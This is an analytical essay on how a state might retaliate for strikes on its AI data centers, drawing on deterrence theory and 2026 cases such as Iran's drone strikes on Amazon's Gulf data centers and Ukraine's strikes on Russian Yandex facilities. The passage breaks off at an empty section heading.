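# How a state might retaliate for a strike on its AI data centers: in kind or in another domain

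## The question and the possible answers

When an attacker destroys a state's largest AI data center, the state loses computing power and whatever ran on it, but it keeps its missiles, ships and nuclear weapons. Compute means the chips, data centers and power supply used to train and run AI systems. A compute strike is a physical or cyber attack that disables a state's data centers or the power they depend on. Intact forces are the armed forces, including nuclear weapons, that the state can still use to retaliate after such a strike. The question is how its government would probably use them, if at all.

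Physical attacks on data centers are recent. On March 1, 2026, a day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* describes the series as unprecedented. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck at least five Russian data centers in eleven days.

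Governments have said little about how they would respond to a strike on their AI data centers. The United States has no clear strategy for deterring attacks on its AI infrastructure, which the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists as a significant gap. Outsiders also don't know where states draw their red lines. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) raises the question of how escalatory an attack on a rival's AI infrastructure would be but does not answer it.

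### Why this is not a disarming strike

Nuclear strategists have mostly worried about a different attack, the disarming strike, which targets a state's nuclear weapons so that the state cannot fire back. Submarines are the standard protection against it. *Speculations on the Dynamics of Cyberconflict*, a 2009 National Academies chapter, explains that an enemy could not escape retaliation no matter how well its first strike on the United States went, because missiles at sea would survive.

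A strike on data centers leaves the victim able to retaliate, so the attacker's safety depends on the victim deciding that a harsh response is not worth the consequences. The victim also has less reason to rush than a government that fears a disarming strike and has to consider firing its missiles before it loses them. It can still use its missiles a week later. That ought to favor a considered response, although the National Academies warn that leaders often feel intense pressure to act at once and, lacking information, may assume the worst about the damage.

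The contrast is less sharp if the armed forces depend on the destroyed machines, for instance to process intelligence, or if the government believes that AI will decide the nuclear balance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) reports that some analysts fear a far more capable AI could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers or make a leak-proof missile defense possible. Others are less worried. A government that shared the fear would see the loss of its main training site as a threat to its nuclear weapons too, though a slower one.

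### Terms

*Cross Domain Deterrence and Hybrid Conflict* (Sweijs and Zilincik, 2019) defines deterrence as using the prospect of harm to persuade an opponent not to take a specified action. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm after an attack, and works only if the opponent believes that the state is able and willing to carry out the threat. Deterrence by denial makes an attack too difficult or too unrewarding to be worth trying. For data centers, denial means air defenses, spare capacity and backups in other countries. Once a strike has happened, deterrence has failed at least once, and retaliation is largely an attempt to restore it before the next strike.

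A threshold is a line between kinds of action that both sides notice, such as the line between cyber attack and bombing. Proportionality is the match in size between attack and answer. One can count it in money, in lives, in lost computing power or in military effect, and the counts will often disagree. (The legal term is narrower.)

Retaliation in kind hits the same type of target as the original attack. After a compute strike, this means a mirror strike, an attack on the attacker's own data centers. Cross-domain retaliation uses a different type of weapon or hits a different type of target. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), who study cross-domain deterrence, give the example of economic sanctions or a military strike in response to a cyber attack. Cross-domain retaliation may be milder or harsher than the original attack. It counts as cross-domain escalation only if it also raises the level of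 violence or the stakes.

### A change of domain and a rise in severity

People easily confuse those last two ideas. Manzo (2011), in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, argued that officials should keep them separate and judge an attack by its real-world effects, whichever domain it happens in. His examples, from an imagined conflict between the United States and China, show how domain and severity can vary independently.

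Suppose China destroys an American satellite with a missile, and the United States destroys a Chinese satellite in return. The two strikes are of the same type and look equal in size, but Manzo noted that China loses less than the United States if its military operations depend less on satellites. By the same reasoning, retaliation in kind can be harsher than the attack, as it would be if the United States struck first and China destroyed an American satellite in return.

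Answers in another domain vary just as much. If China only dazzles or jams American satellites, the United States might use a cyber attack to scramble China's space-tracking data. This can be called proportionate, since it affects only systems that China is already using against American satellites and causes no physical destruction. Bombing anti-satellite weapons on the Chinese mainland, by contrast, would move the fighting from orbit to Chinese soil. Manzo suggested that crossing this geographic threshold could make the bombing escalatory even after China had physically destroyed a satellite.

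These labels all depend on perception and context. Chinese officials might not distinguish a cyber attack on military networks from one on the networks that support domestic security, and might then take a "proportionate" response as an assault on the regime. An act that escalates a crisis may be proportionate in a limited war and feeble in a large one. Manzo thought two governments would agree most easily about responses of the same type and least easily about responses in a different domain, where they need a shared standard of equivalence. He drew on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who had described a tendency in war "to make the punishment fit the character of the crime", which helps the opponent see what the punishment is for. Gurantz's theory of in-kind retaliation also deals with this tendency.

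Two data centers of the same size may be very unequal losses, depending on what ran in them and whether their owners can run it elsewhere.

### Five answers

The victim can **absorb the loss and rebuild**, to deny the attacker its gain and end the exchange before it grows. It can also impose sanctions and diplomatic penalties, the responses that *AI Security Priorities* gives as examples, since neither involves force. Good preparation makes restraint much easier. A Russian attack destroyed a data center of the Ukrainian hosting company MiroHost in Kyiv on September 23, 2026, but only about one client in twenty was affected, because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). Recovery would probably be harder after the loss of an AI data center, because training a large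 AI model needs great numbers of scarce chips and is harder to move than websites.

A **mirror strike** makes the attacker suffer the type of loss it inflicted. When the two states compete in AI, it is also meant to keep the attacker from pulling ahead while the victim rebuilds. It requires mutual exposure, meaning that each side can destroy valuable compute belonging to the other.

An **attack on other economic targets**, such as refineries, ports or banks, is meant to hurt the original attacker when it has little compute of its own or keeps it out of reach. Iran's choice of targets in 2026 partly followed this logic. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, a British defense institute, interprets the data center strikes as part of an attempt to re-establish deterrence by asymmetric methods. Iran sought to hurt America's Gulf allies, run down scarce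 air defense stockpiles and impose economic costs, which it did mainly by closing the Strait of Hormuz.

**Conventional military attack** can destroy the units that carried out the strike, so that they cannot repeat it, or show that the government treats a company's server halls as it treats national territory. *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, proposes that the United States announce in advance a clear policy that an attack on critical American companies' assets is an attack on the United States, with some deliberate vagueness about which companies count. Israel's air strikes on Hamas hackers in May 2019, which Sweijs and Zilincik cite, are a small precedent for answering a cyberattack with a physical one.

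A **nuclear threat** is meant to deter further strikes by raising the prospect of a disaster that neither side could control. The victim hopes never to carry it out. The National Academies note that the United States has long reserved the right to use nuclear weapons in response to an overwhelming conventional attack or the use of chemical and biological weapons. A nuclear threat over a data center would be harder to make credible. Sweijs and Zilincik observe that nobody would believe a threat of nuclear attack in response to cyber espionage, and destroying a data center with few or no deaths is much closer in severity to espionage than to invasion.

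The case for taking nuclear threats seriously is that the compute was for developing AI that might decide the balance of power between states. According to *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), governments could accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid an existential threat to their sovereignty if they expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes a similar argument, citing the Cuban missile crisis as a precedent. Both papers concern a state considering an attack on a rival's AI program. But the victim of a compute strike may also come to fear a rival's decisive advantage, since its own program is in ruins and the attacker's is still running. The strength of that fear would depend on how close the rival seemed to a decisive lead, which no outsider can know in advance.

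A government may of course combine these answers, or begin with one and move to another.

### Four tests

The same four questions apply to every answer and to every historical case.

- *Does the answer impose a cost the attacker cares about?* The National Academies put it in terms of targets: a threat has to point at something whose loss would matter enough to the other side's leaders to change their decision. In a country that depends little on information technology, such targets are hard to find among its computers.
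- *Can the attacker tell what it answers?* An answer that the other side takes for an unprovoked new attack invites a fresh reply. Retaliation in kind has an advantage here, and so does a public statement. Cyber attacks do badly, because they arrive against a constant background of hacking by criminals and vandals.
- *Can the victim carry it out?* Intact forces are no guarantee. The weapons have to reach the target, and an attacker that knows when it will strike can strengthen its own defenses just beforehand.
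- *Does it leave a recognizable place to stop?* Both sides need some line at which each can believe that the other has finished. Bombing at least ends visibly when the bombs stop falling. After a cyber exchange each side may still have hidden software in the other's networks, and neither has much reason to believe a promise that it is gone.

The tests can conflict. A heavier response is more likely to do harm that matters, but it is also more likely to cross a threshold and provoke further retaliation.

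### The closest case so far

The exchange between Ukraine and Russia in the autumn of 2026 is the closest case yet to a mirror strike. In late September Russian forces hit Ukrainian data centers and internet providers, cutting service to around 100,000 households by official Ukrainian estimates. On October 8 Ukrainian drones struck a data center in Sasovo owned by Yandex, a Russian internet company. According to Babel's *Zelensky on the attack on the data center in Russia*, the site held two of Yandex's three supercomputers for training AI models. President Volodymyr Zelensky told journalists that day, "We always respond in kind" (Hyatt 2026, *'We always respond in kind'*). Ukraine hit two more Yandex sites by October 11, then data centers serving Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, on October 14 and the social network VKontakte on October 18.

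Ukraine's retaliation succeeded in harming Russia. Banking, ride-hailing and chatbots failed across the country, and most experts expected repairs to take months if not years, according to Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026). The attack probably hurt Russia more than the September strikes had hurt Ukraine, because Ukraine had stored critical data in allied countries, while Russian law requires companies to keep theirs at home. As in Manzo's satellite example, both sides lost the same type of target but suffered very different losses. Zelensky's statement plainly linked the attack to the Russian strikes. Ukraine could carry it out because Russia has too few air defenses for its size.

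The exchange had no obvious stopping point. Within days of striking Yandex's data centers, Ukraine struck those of other owners. On December 2 the Russian Defense Ministry claimed a new strike on a data center in Dnipro that it said served the Ukrainian armed forces, according to *Russian strikes hit Ukrainian data center, logistics hubs, locomotive*, from the state news agency TASS. To absorb the damage, President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centers to reserve 10 percent of their capacity for possible government use, according to TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* (2026). The strikes in kind do not by themselves explain why the fighting continued, since both sides were already bombing each other's infrastructure and had military reasons to go on.

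Russia is a nuclear-armed state that lost AI compute while its forces could still retaliate, so the case fits the question, with two limits. First, the war was already more than four years old, so the data center strikes did not cross the threshold from peace to war. Second, the strikes did not take away a lead in AI, because Russia did not have one. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* cites an estimate from a Kremlin-aligned university that the country is as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

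Other cases fill some of the gaps. Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers in March 2026 hit an American company's property in third countries, so it is unclear whose role it was to retaliate. Later in that war, Iran retaliated for attacks on a bank's data center and a nuclear site, but it had no nuclear weapons to threaten with. The sabotage and bombing of Iran's nuclear program in 2010 and 2025 hit a technology that its government prized as others now prize AI, though the targets were not compute. Russia and Ukraine's strikes on each other's energy systems provide a much longer record of retaliation in kind, but also within a full-scale war. Researchers can ask the exact question in surveys and war games, but participants don't face the consequences of their answers. Theoretical work includes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the 2025 proposal that rivals deter bids for AI dominance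 by threatening sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the risk of escalation is a substantive downside of MAIM. A strike on a training campus during a US-China crisis would match the question most closely, but this scenario is hypothetical.

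## Iran's strikes on Amazon data centers in March 2026 and how those hit responded

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on February 28, 2026. They killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and hit missile sites, air defenses and command centers. Within three hours, Iran was firing missiles at Israel and at Gulf states that host American forces, including the United Arab Emirates (UAE), where they use an air base, and Bahrain, home of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet.

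Any response to the data center strikes is hard to pick out because they were a small part of a very large bombardment, which soon reached well beyond military bases. On March 1 Iranian weapons, or debris from intercepted ones, struck Dubai's airport and started a fire at the port of Jebel Ali. Over the following weeks Iran attacked oil and gas sites in the Gulf and closed the Strait of Hormuz. On March 13 the United States attacked Kharg Island, Iran's main oil export terminal. By the end of March, the UAE said its air defenses had engaged more than 400 ballistic missiles and 1,900 drones. A ceasefire followed on April 8.

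### The damage

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out computing and storage from groups of data centers called regions. Each region has several availability zones, each with one or more data centers. AWS keeps the zones apart so that a fire or power cut in one should leave the others running.

The failures came over two days, according to AWS's status log, though most accounts date the strikes to March 1. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, "objects" struck a data center in one of the three UAE zones and started a fire. Firefighters cut the power, including the generators. The main storage service, which AWS designed to survive the total loss of one zone, kept running normally. At about 10 the next morning, a second UAE zone began to fail. Customers could no longer start new servers anywhere in the region, storage requests failed at high rates, and the management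 console broke down. A zone in Bahrain had begun to fail three minutes earlier, according to the copy of AWS's messages in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026).

AWS did not mention drones for a day and a half. When 404 Media asked about the outage, Amazon would not confirm that an Iranian attack had caused it and referred reporters to its online dashboard. AWS then announced that drones had "directly struck" two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike "in close proximity" had damaged a third in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting.

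The damage inside the buildings may have been modest at first. CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict* cites a Business Insider report that one UAE site had just over an inch of floodwater and lost more than a dozen racks of rented servers, along with some others. The same report attributed the shutdown of a second site to an "indirect impact" and a small fire, which seems to conflict with AWS's statement that drones hit both sites directly.

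On March 3, after the strikes, at least 25 AWS services were down and 34 more were running poorly, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026). Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, as Kahn reported in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Government entities also depended on the impaired services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). The sites were general-purpose cloud data centers, but AWS listed its tools for building and running AI models among the disrupted services.

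AWS's estimate of the repair time grew from several hours on March 1 to at least a day on March 2 and several months on April 30. On September 15 it gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in the first UAE zone it had lost. Damage across several zones in Bahrain had exceeded what its backup arrangements could withstand, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had moved out before Bahrain lost a second zone in April, according to a Reuters report in The Times of Israel, *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. In mid-November AWS still listed the UAE region as disrupted.

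### Did Iran mean to hit them?

Iran's Fars News Agency said on Telegram that the Bahrain strike was meant "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for the drone strikes as a whole and cited Amazon's support for the American military.

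The data centers plausibly had some connection to the US military. The US armed forces run part of their computing on AWS, including some intelligence work with Anthropic's AI model Claude, as Kahn notes. AWS also shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. But nobody has shown that any military work was running in the buildings Iran damaged. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim. The US military did not disclose whether it had lost anything, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*.

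RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used the sites. Cloud companies don't publish who their clients are or where each client's work runs, and they can move work between regions. Iran's stated purpose, to find out what the sites were used for, was a strange reason to bomb them. Iran might have learned something if American operations had visibly faltered afterwards, but it could not have counted on that. Iran gave this explanation for the attack in Bahrain, the one site that, by Amazon's account, no drone hit directly.

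Iran may have hit Amazon's data centers unintentionally and claimed the hits afterwards. By March 2 the UAE had detected 689 drones and reported shooting down all but 44. Drones and falling wreckage had by then hit an airport and hotels, so damage to a data center is not in itself evidence that Iran targeted it. An Iranian news agency published a list of "legitimate targets" that named AWS, Google, Microsoft and other American technology companies, but only after the strikes. Capacity's *Data centres in the line of fire?* (2026), published on March 9, treated the question of intent as unresolved.

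RUSI nonetheless judges it highly likely that Iran targeted the UAE sites deliberately. Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, and a data center is a large target for the drones it used. If AWS is right that drones directly struck two of its facilities in separate zones, then two of the few dozen drones that got through hit the same company's buildings within about a day, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. Intent is less clear in Bahrain, where the drone may have been aimed at something else nearby.

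According to RUSI, the strikes raise largely the same strategic questions whether Iran's surviving leaders or a junior commander chose the targets. That seems right for anyone deciding how to protect a data center. But who chose them matters more to a government deciding whether to retaliate, because punishing Tehran for a junior commander's decision may not change what other commanders do.

If the strikes were deliberate, economic pressure explains them better than military usefulness does. The Gulf states had invested heavily to attract American technology companies, and they relied on a reputation as safe, neutral places to build. RUSI argues that the drones damaged this reputation and put billions of dollars of investment at risk. An American company was also a better target than a Chinese one such as Alibaba, because American technology companies drive the US stock market and losses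 there would hurt President Donald Trump's economic agenda. Ordinary people also felt the war's effects when payments and banking apps failed.

On this reading, the strikes were mostly cross-domain retaliation, since Iran answered an air campaign against its leaders and armed forces partly by attacking a foreign company's data centers. The label is imperfect because, according to RUSI, the American and Israeli campaign also included physical and cyber attacks on Iran's digital infrastructure.

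Whether the strikes were lawful depends on the same missing facts. A data center that serves both civilians and armed forces can be a lawful target, but the expected military benefit has to outweigh the harm to civilians. That harm includes lost data and failures in other critical services, even if nobody dies in the building. RUSI doubts the strikes would necessarily have passed this test even if the sites had hosted American or Israeli military work.

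### What each of the victims did

No government is known to have announced a reprisal for the data centers specifically.

The UAE condemned Iran's attacks as a violation of its sovereignty, closed its embassy in Tehran and withdrew its diplomats. On March 28 it announced that it was beginning to revoke Iranians' residence permits. It took these measures in response to the bombardment as a whole, which had by then killed civilians and shut down oil and gas facilities. Its visible military effort was air defense, with British and Australian help. Newspapers reported in May that the UAE had also secretly bombed Iran, including an oil refinery on Lavan Island in early April. The UAE neither confirmed nor denied the refinery attack, and no known evidence connects it to the strikes on Amazon's data centers. A secret raid would also have been a poor response to those strikes, because Iran could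 not have known what the raid was retaliation for.

Bahrain joined the UAE and four other Arab states on March 26 in condemning Iran's attacks on their territory and infrastructure. Its known role in responding to the data center strike itself was in the recovery, during which Amazon said it worked closely with local authorities.

The United States continued the war. Secretary of State Marco Rubio reaffirmed its commitment to the UAE's security in March, again without singling out the data centers. The timing of American bombing after March 1 doesn't show that it was a response to the strikes on Amazon, because the campaign had begun the day before for other reasons and would presumably have continued if every drone had missed the company's buildings.

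That left most of the response to Amazon. It evacuated staff and routed traffic away from the damaged zones. Its engineers changed the storage software to run with fewer working sites and prioritized the tools customers needed to copy their data out. On March 2 AWS advised customers in the Middle East to consider moving their work to the United States, Europe or Asia, and by the next day it was strongly urging them to move. It later suspended billing in the UAE region and began replacing equipment there, while promising to stay in both countries.

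Moving to another region worked for most customers, but those whose only copy of their data was in a lost zone could not move it. Some also had to consider data residency rules, which restrict where certain data may be stored, as AWS reminded them when it recommended other regions. RUSI asks whether the law is flexible enough to let a country's critical services move abroad in an emergency. It also questions how much safety the move offers if an enemy has declared the company's data centers targets anywhere.

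AWS did not mention insurance in its public updates. Commercial property policies commonly exclude war damage, so Amazon may have borne much of the cost itself, which it could afford. The company has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, and AWS took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter, according to Haranas. Relative to their size, customers who permanently lost data may have been hurt more than Amazon.

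The response that dealt most directly with data centers was the UAE's review of how to build them. In September, according to the Reuters report in The Times of Israel, the country was revising its plans for a major AI project and considering whether to disperse the facilities, bury them and make them blast-resistant. Drone defenses near the sites are another option, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*.

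This is deterrence by denial, and it adds to the cost of projects that are already expensive. The strikes may already have done some of the economic harm that RUSI thinks Iran intended. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the capacity of a 5-gigawatt complex in the UAE announced in May 2025, but more than a year later it had not signed a lease. The war is an obvious reason not to sign, though perhaps not the only one.

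### American property on Gulf soil

The strikes harmed several parties in different countries, so it was less clear which government had to deal with the loss than if a state had lost a data center that its own company built on its own territory. Amazon, an American company, lost buildings and equipment, while banks, businesses and public bodies in the Gulf lost services and sometimes data. The strikes also hit the territory of the UAE and Bahrain. The US military may or may not have lost anything.

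Each party therefore had a fairly weak reason to retaliate for the data centers in particular. The buildings were outside the United States and belonged to a company that could pay to replace them. The United States was already bombing Iran heavily, so one more raid, labeled a reprisal for Amazon, would have added little pressure. Striking Iranian data centers in return was not very promising either, because Iran had few whose loss would have matched Amazon's.

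The Gulf governments had the clearest grievance because the strikes hit their territory, but data centers mattered less to them than airports, ports and oil fields. Their countries were also within easy reach of Iranian drones. Their main decision was whether to join the war openly, and damage to three data centers was unlikely to determine that.

Amazon has not publicly explained why it declined to comment on whether the sites did military work, but it had an interest in keeping quiet. Confirming it would have supported Iran's argument that the sites were legitimate targets. Denying it might have annoyed an important customer or drawn attention to other sites that did do such work.

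This division probably weakens deterrence, because an attacker can hurt an American company and a Gulf economy with the same drone and has some reason to expect each government to leave the response to the other. It could also strengthen deterrence, since the attack gives several governments a grievance and any of them might retaliate. In March 2026, none of them visibly retaliated for the strikes on Amazon. This is hard to interpret, because governments that were already fighting Iran, or shooting down its missiles every day, had little need to announce a separate reprisal.

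The proposal from the Center for Strategic and International Studies is meant to close this gap by treating an attack on a critical American company as an attack on the United States. In the Gulf, it would commit the United States to fight over buildings in another country. The host country would be closer to the enemy and might suffer much of the retaliation, so it could well prefer that the United States did nothing. Any such promise would need the host's agreement to be believable.

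Absorbing the loss did not end the attacks. Drone activity disrupted AWS in Bahrain again on March 23, as Bensinger (2026) reported for Reuters, and further attacks followed. But a reprisal might not have stopped them either, since Iran kept firing under a bombing campaign far heavier than any likely reprisal for three damaged buildings.

A strike by one great power on another's data centers could draw a different response. The war in the Gulf had already started, so nobody had to decide whether a data center was worth going to war over. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so the case does not show how fear of nuclear escalation would affect a state's response. The damaged sites served regional customers, and their loss did not reduce America's lead in AI. If a rival destroyed a leading training site on American soil in peacetime, Washington could not leave the response to a host government or treat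 the loss as a company's problem.

American companies are also building AI data centers abroad. The Gulf monarchies already host about 2 gigawatts of data center capacity, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, and Kahn writes that the planned campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. A rival that wanted to slow American AI without attacking American territory might start with these sites. Washington would then have to decide whether to treat the loss as its own or the host country's, without a war already under way as there was in March 2026.

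## Iran's reprisals for attacks on a bank data center and a nuclear site in 2026

Later in the same war, Iran twice named a particular attack on its territory and said what it would hit in return. After a March attack on a state-owned bank's building in Tehran, which by some accounts held the bank's data center, Iran threatened banks. After a July attack on the construction site of a nuclear power plant, it claimed to have destroyed an Amazon data center. It was unclear which government should respond when drones hit Amazon on March 1, but in these two cases Iran had lost state property and plainly meant to retaliate.

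### The missile that hit Bank Sepah

In the early hours of March 11, a missile struck a Bank Sepah building on Haghani Street in Tehran. Bank Sepah, Iran's oldest bank, pays much of the country's military, including the Revolutionary Guards, which controls most of Iran's missiles. Iran blamed the United States and Israel together, and it is unclear which of them fired.

Reports differ on what the building was. The Jerusalem Post called it the bank's data center. American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* (2026) describes a "digital security center" that protected the bank's computer systems. A Reuters report carried by ARY News, *Iran threatens to target banks linked to US, Israel* (2026), cites an Iranian news agency that called it an administrative building. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, spoke of a branch "full of employees". These descriptions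 could all be true of one building, but the choice of words mattered to both sides because a data center used to pay soldiers sounds like a military target, unlike a bank branch.

Several employees died, according to Iranian state television. Online services at Bank Sepah and at a second state bank, Bank Melli, had failed the day before the missile hit, in what The Jerusalem Post called an apparent cyber attack. Iranian media denied that anyone had hacked the banks and blamed a "system switch". On March 11 customers of both banks could still use only their cards. In *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026), IranWire doubts that the missile and the outage were directly connected, because damage at one location would not normally stop an entire banking network. That seems right, since the outage came first and also affected Bank Melli, whose building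 nobody had bombed.

The missile may have done more harm to the military payroll. Iran International, an opposition broadcaster in London, reported that the bank was processing soldiers' salaries when the missile struck. The Jerusalem Post expected that the bank would be unable to pay them for some time.

So even if the building was a data center, this was a small strike on computing capacity. Nothing suggests that the building held AI systems, and most of the visible disruption probably had another cause.

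### What Iran threatened and what it hit

Within hours, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a spokesman for Iran's military command, called the attack "illegitimate and uncommon". He said it was forcing Iran to target "economic centres and banks" linked to the United States and Israel in the region. He also told people across the Middle East to stay a kilometer away from banks. Araghchi promised that the armed forces would "exact retribution for this crime".

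Threatening banks in response to an attack on a bank is close to retaliation in kind, and Iranian state media presented it that way. But Iran also threatened "economic centres", a much wider category that covers most of what it had already been hitting in the Gulf, including an airport and a port. Part of the threat was therefore to continue existing attacks.

Two days later a drone attack damaged a building in Dubai's financial district, where Goldman Sachs and other banks have offices. The damage was minor, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran wages economic war in hopes of outlasting U.S. and Israel* (2026). This attack comes closest to retaliation in kind for the strike on the bank data center, and its timing and target fit the threat. It could also have been a coincidence, since by March 14 the UAE had counted 1,600 Iranian drones since the war began, more than 100 a day, and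 many were aimed at or fell on civilian places. The attacks on Dubai also disrupted banks that weren't hit. Citibank and Standard Chartered told employees to work remotely, and one asset manager said investors were considering a move to Hong Kong.

A cyber attack would have been retaliation in kind for the suspected one on Iran's banks. Hackers who support Iran had claimed attacks on the websites of Riyadh Bank and the Bank of Jordan and on Israeli payment systems, but American Banker takes these claims from a threat report dated March 2, nine days before the missile, so they can't have been a response to it. Drones and missiles were easier for Iran to use, because its internet traffic had fallen to between 1 and 4 percent of normal when the war began. Unit 42, the research team that wrote the threat report, expected this to hinder sophisticated attacks by Iran's state-aligned hackers.

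Iran also threatened technology companies. An Iranian news agency had already published a list of "legitimate targets" when, around March 31, the Revolutionary Guards threatened companies including Nvidia, Apple and Meta. The Guards accused them of supporting military operations against Iran and warned employees to evacuate their workplaces. W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran named 18 companies in all. Not all were American, as the list included G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi.

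Within days the Guards claimed an attack on an Amazon building in Bahrain. The claim is credible. Bahrain's Interior Ministry reported a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. The timing also fits AWS's loss of its second Bahrain zone in April, which took the whole region offline, according to The Times of Israel. This attack seems to have done more lasting damage to computing than any other that followed the Bank Sepah strike.

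The evidence that it was a reprisal for the attack on the bank is weak, however. It came three weeks later, and the Guards had justified their warning by citing the companies' alleged work for the American and Israeli militaries. Iran could have said it was retaliating for an attack on a data center, but its officials had described the Tehran building as a bank.

Iran next threatened to annihilate Stargate UAE, a planned $30 billion AI data center in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia. Iran is not known to have attacked the site. The April 8 ceasefire, meant to last two weeks, followed soon after.

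### The June truce and its collapse

The ceasefire led to a broader truce. On June 17, President Trump signed a memorandum of understanding with Iran. Gulf News' *Why the US–Iran deal collapsed* (2026) sets out its terms. Both sides declared a permanent end to military operations. Iran agreed to use its "best efforts" to give merchant ships safe passage through the Strait of Hormuz for 60 days. The United States agreed to lift its naval blockade and let Iran sell oil while the two countries negotiated limits on Iran's nuclear program.

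About a week later, Iran fired on ships that were sailing along the coast of Oman to avoid its control of the strait, according to The Indian Express' *US-Iran war*. American forces bombed Iran in response, and Iran attacked Jordan, Kuwait and Bahrain, which all host American forces. On June 28, a US official said the two governments had agreed to stop the attacks and resume talks, according to The Straits Times' *Iran, US agree to halt attacks and renew talks* (2026).

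That pause lasted about ten days. On July 8, after an attack on another merchant ship, the United States struck Iran again and Trump declared the memorandum over. Daily American strikes began on July 11. On July 17 two American service members died in Jordan, the first American deaths Washington had reported since the fighting resumed. Two days later the United States struck Iran to "punish" it for the deaths, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Watchdog Calls for Restraint as Iran Says US Attacked Unfinished* (2026).

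### Darkhovin and the claim against Amazon

Iran's atomic energy organization said that several projectiles hit the Darkhovin nuclear power plant in southwestern Iran at about 3:39 a.m. on July 19, and it blamed the United States. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, said that construction of the plant was at a very early stage and that its inspectors had found no nuclear material there on their last visit. The agency saw no radiation risk and said it was looking into the reports, according to The Tribune's *IAEA looking into reports of an overnight attack* (2026).

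The site mattered to Iran mostly as a symbol. The country's atomic energy organization said it represented the nation's dignity and scientific self-sufficiency. A foreign ministry spokesman said the attack showed that the United States had "a problem with Iran's progress and development", The New Region reported. A deputy foreign minister promised "appropriate" action.

On July 21, or late on July 20 by some accounts, the Revolutionary Guards said that several cruise missiles had "targeted and destroyed" the infrastructure of Amazon's data center in Bahrain. They called the attack their response to the strike on Darkhovin, which they described as a non-military facility. AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain* reprints the statement and notes that nobody had independently verified the claim.

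Almost no evidence has emerged since to support the claim. Amazon did not comment, and *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (Thubron, 2026) found no independent evidence of a strike. Bahrain confirmed that it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not say what the missiles were aimed at, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*. AWS's public status page could not show whether a strike had occurred, because it already listed the Bahrain region as unavailable. AWS's September update attributed that outage to the events of March and April.

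The missiles may have hit the site, Bahrain may have shot them down, or the Guards may have exaggerated. In each case, Iran announced the destruction of a data center that had not served customers for more than three months. Iran could tell its own public that it had punished an American company without giving Washington much new damage to avenge, because Amazon had little left to lose there. Iran's missile attack on the Al Udeid air base in Qatar in 2025 was also a limited and very public reply to an attack on its nuclear program.

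Washington did not visibly respond to the claim. American forces kept bombing Iran, as they had every day since July 11. On July 21 they hit military operations centers, maritime forces, aircraft hangars, logistics sites and drone storage sites. The US military said the aim was to "further degrade" Iran's ability to threaten merchant ships, more than 30 of which Iran had attacked in the strait (Al-Monitor, *US military says it has ended its latest strikes on Iran*, 2026). They hit similar targets the next night (Singh, *US military completes 12th straight night of strikes on Iran*, 2026), and a thirteenth round followed on July 23. The United States had also restored its blockade. It would probably have taken all these steps even if Iran had never mentioned Amazon.

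The war has not formally ended. The memorandum lapsed on August 17 without a replacement, and a week later the United States imposed new sanctions. In late November the Bulgarian news site Actualno reported that both sides were still carrying out occasional strikes and the blockade remained, although Trump saw no need for another large operation. Araghchi said Iran wanted an agreement that would rule out further war, and Trump said Iran's terms were unacceptable (The Korea Times, *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable*, 2026). By November 29 the two governments were passing messages through Qatar and Pakistan. No further Iranian attack on an Amazon data center is known after the July claim.

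### How badly damaged Iran's forces were

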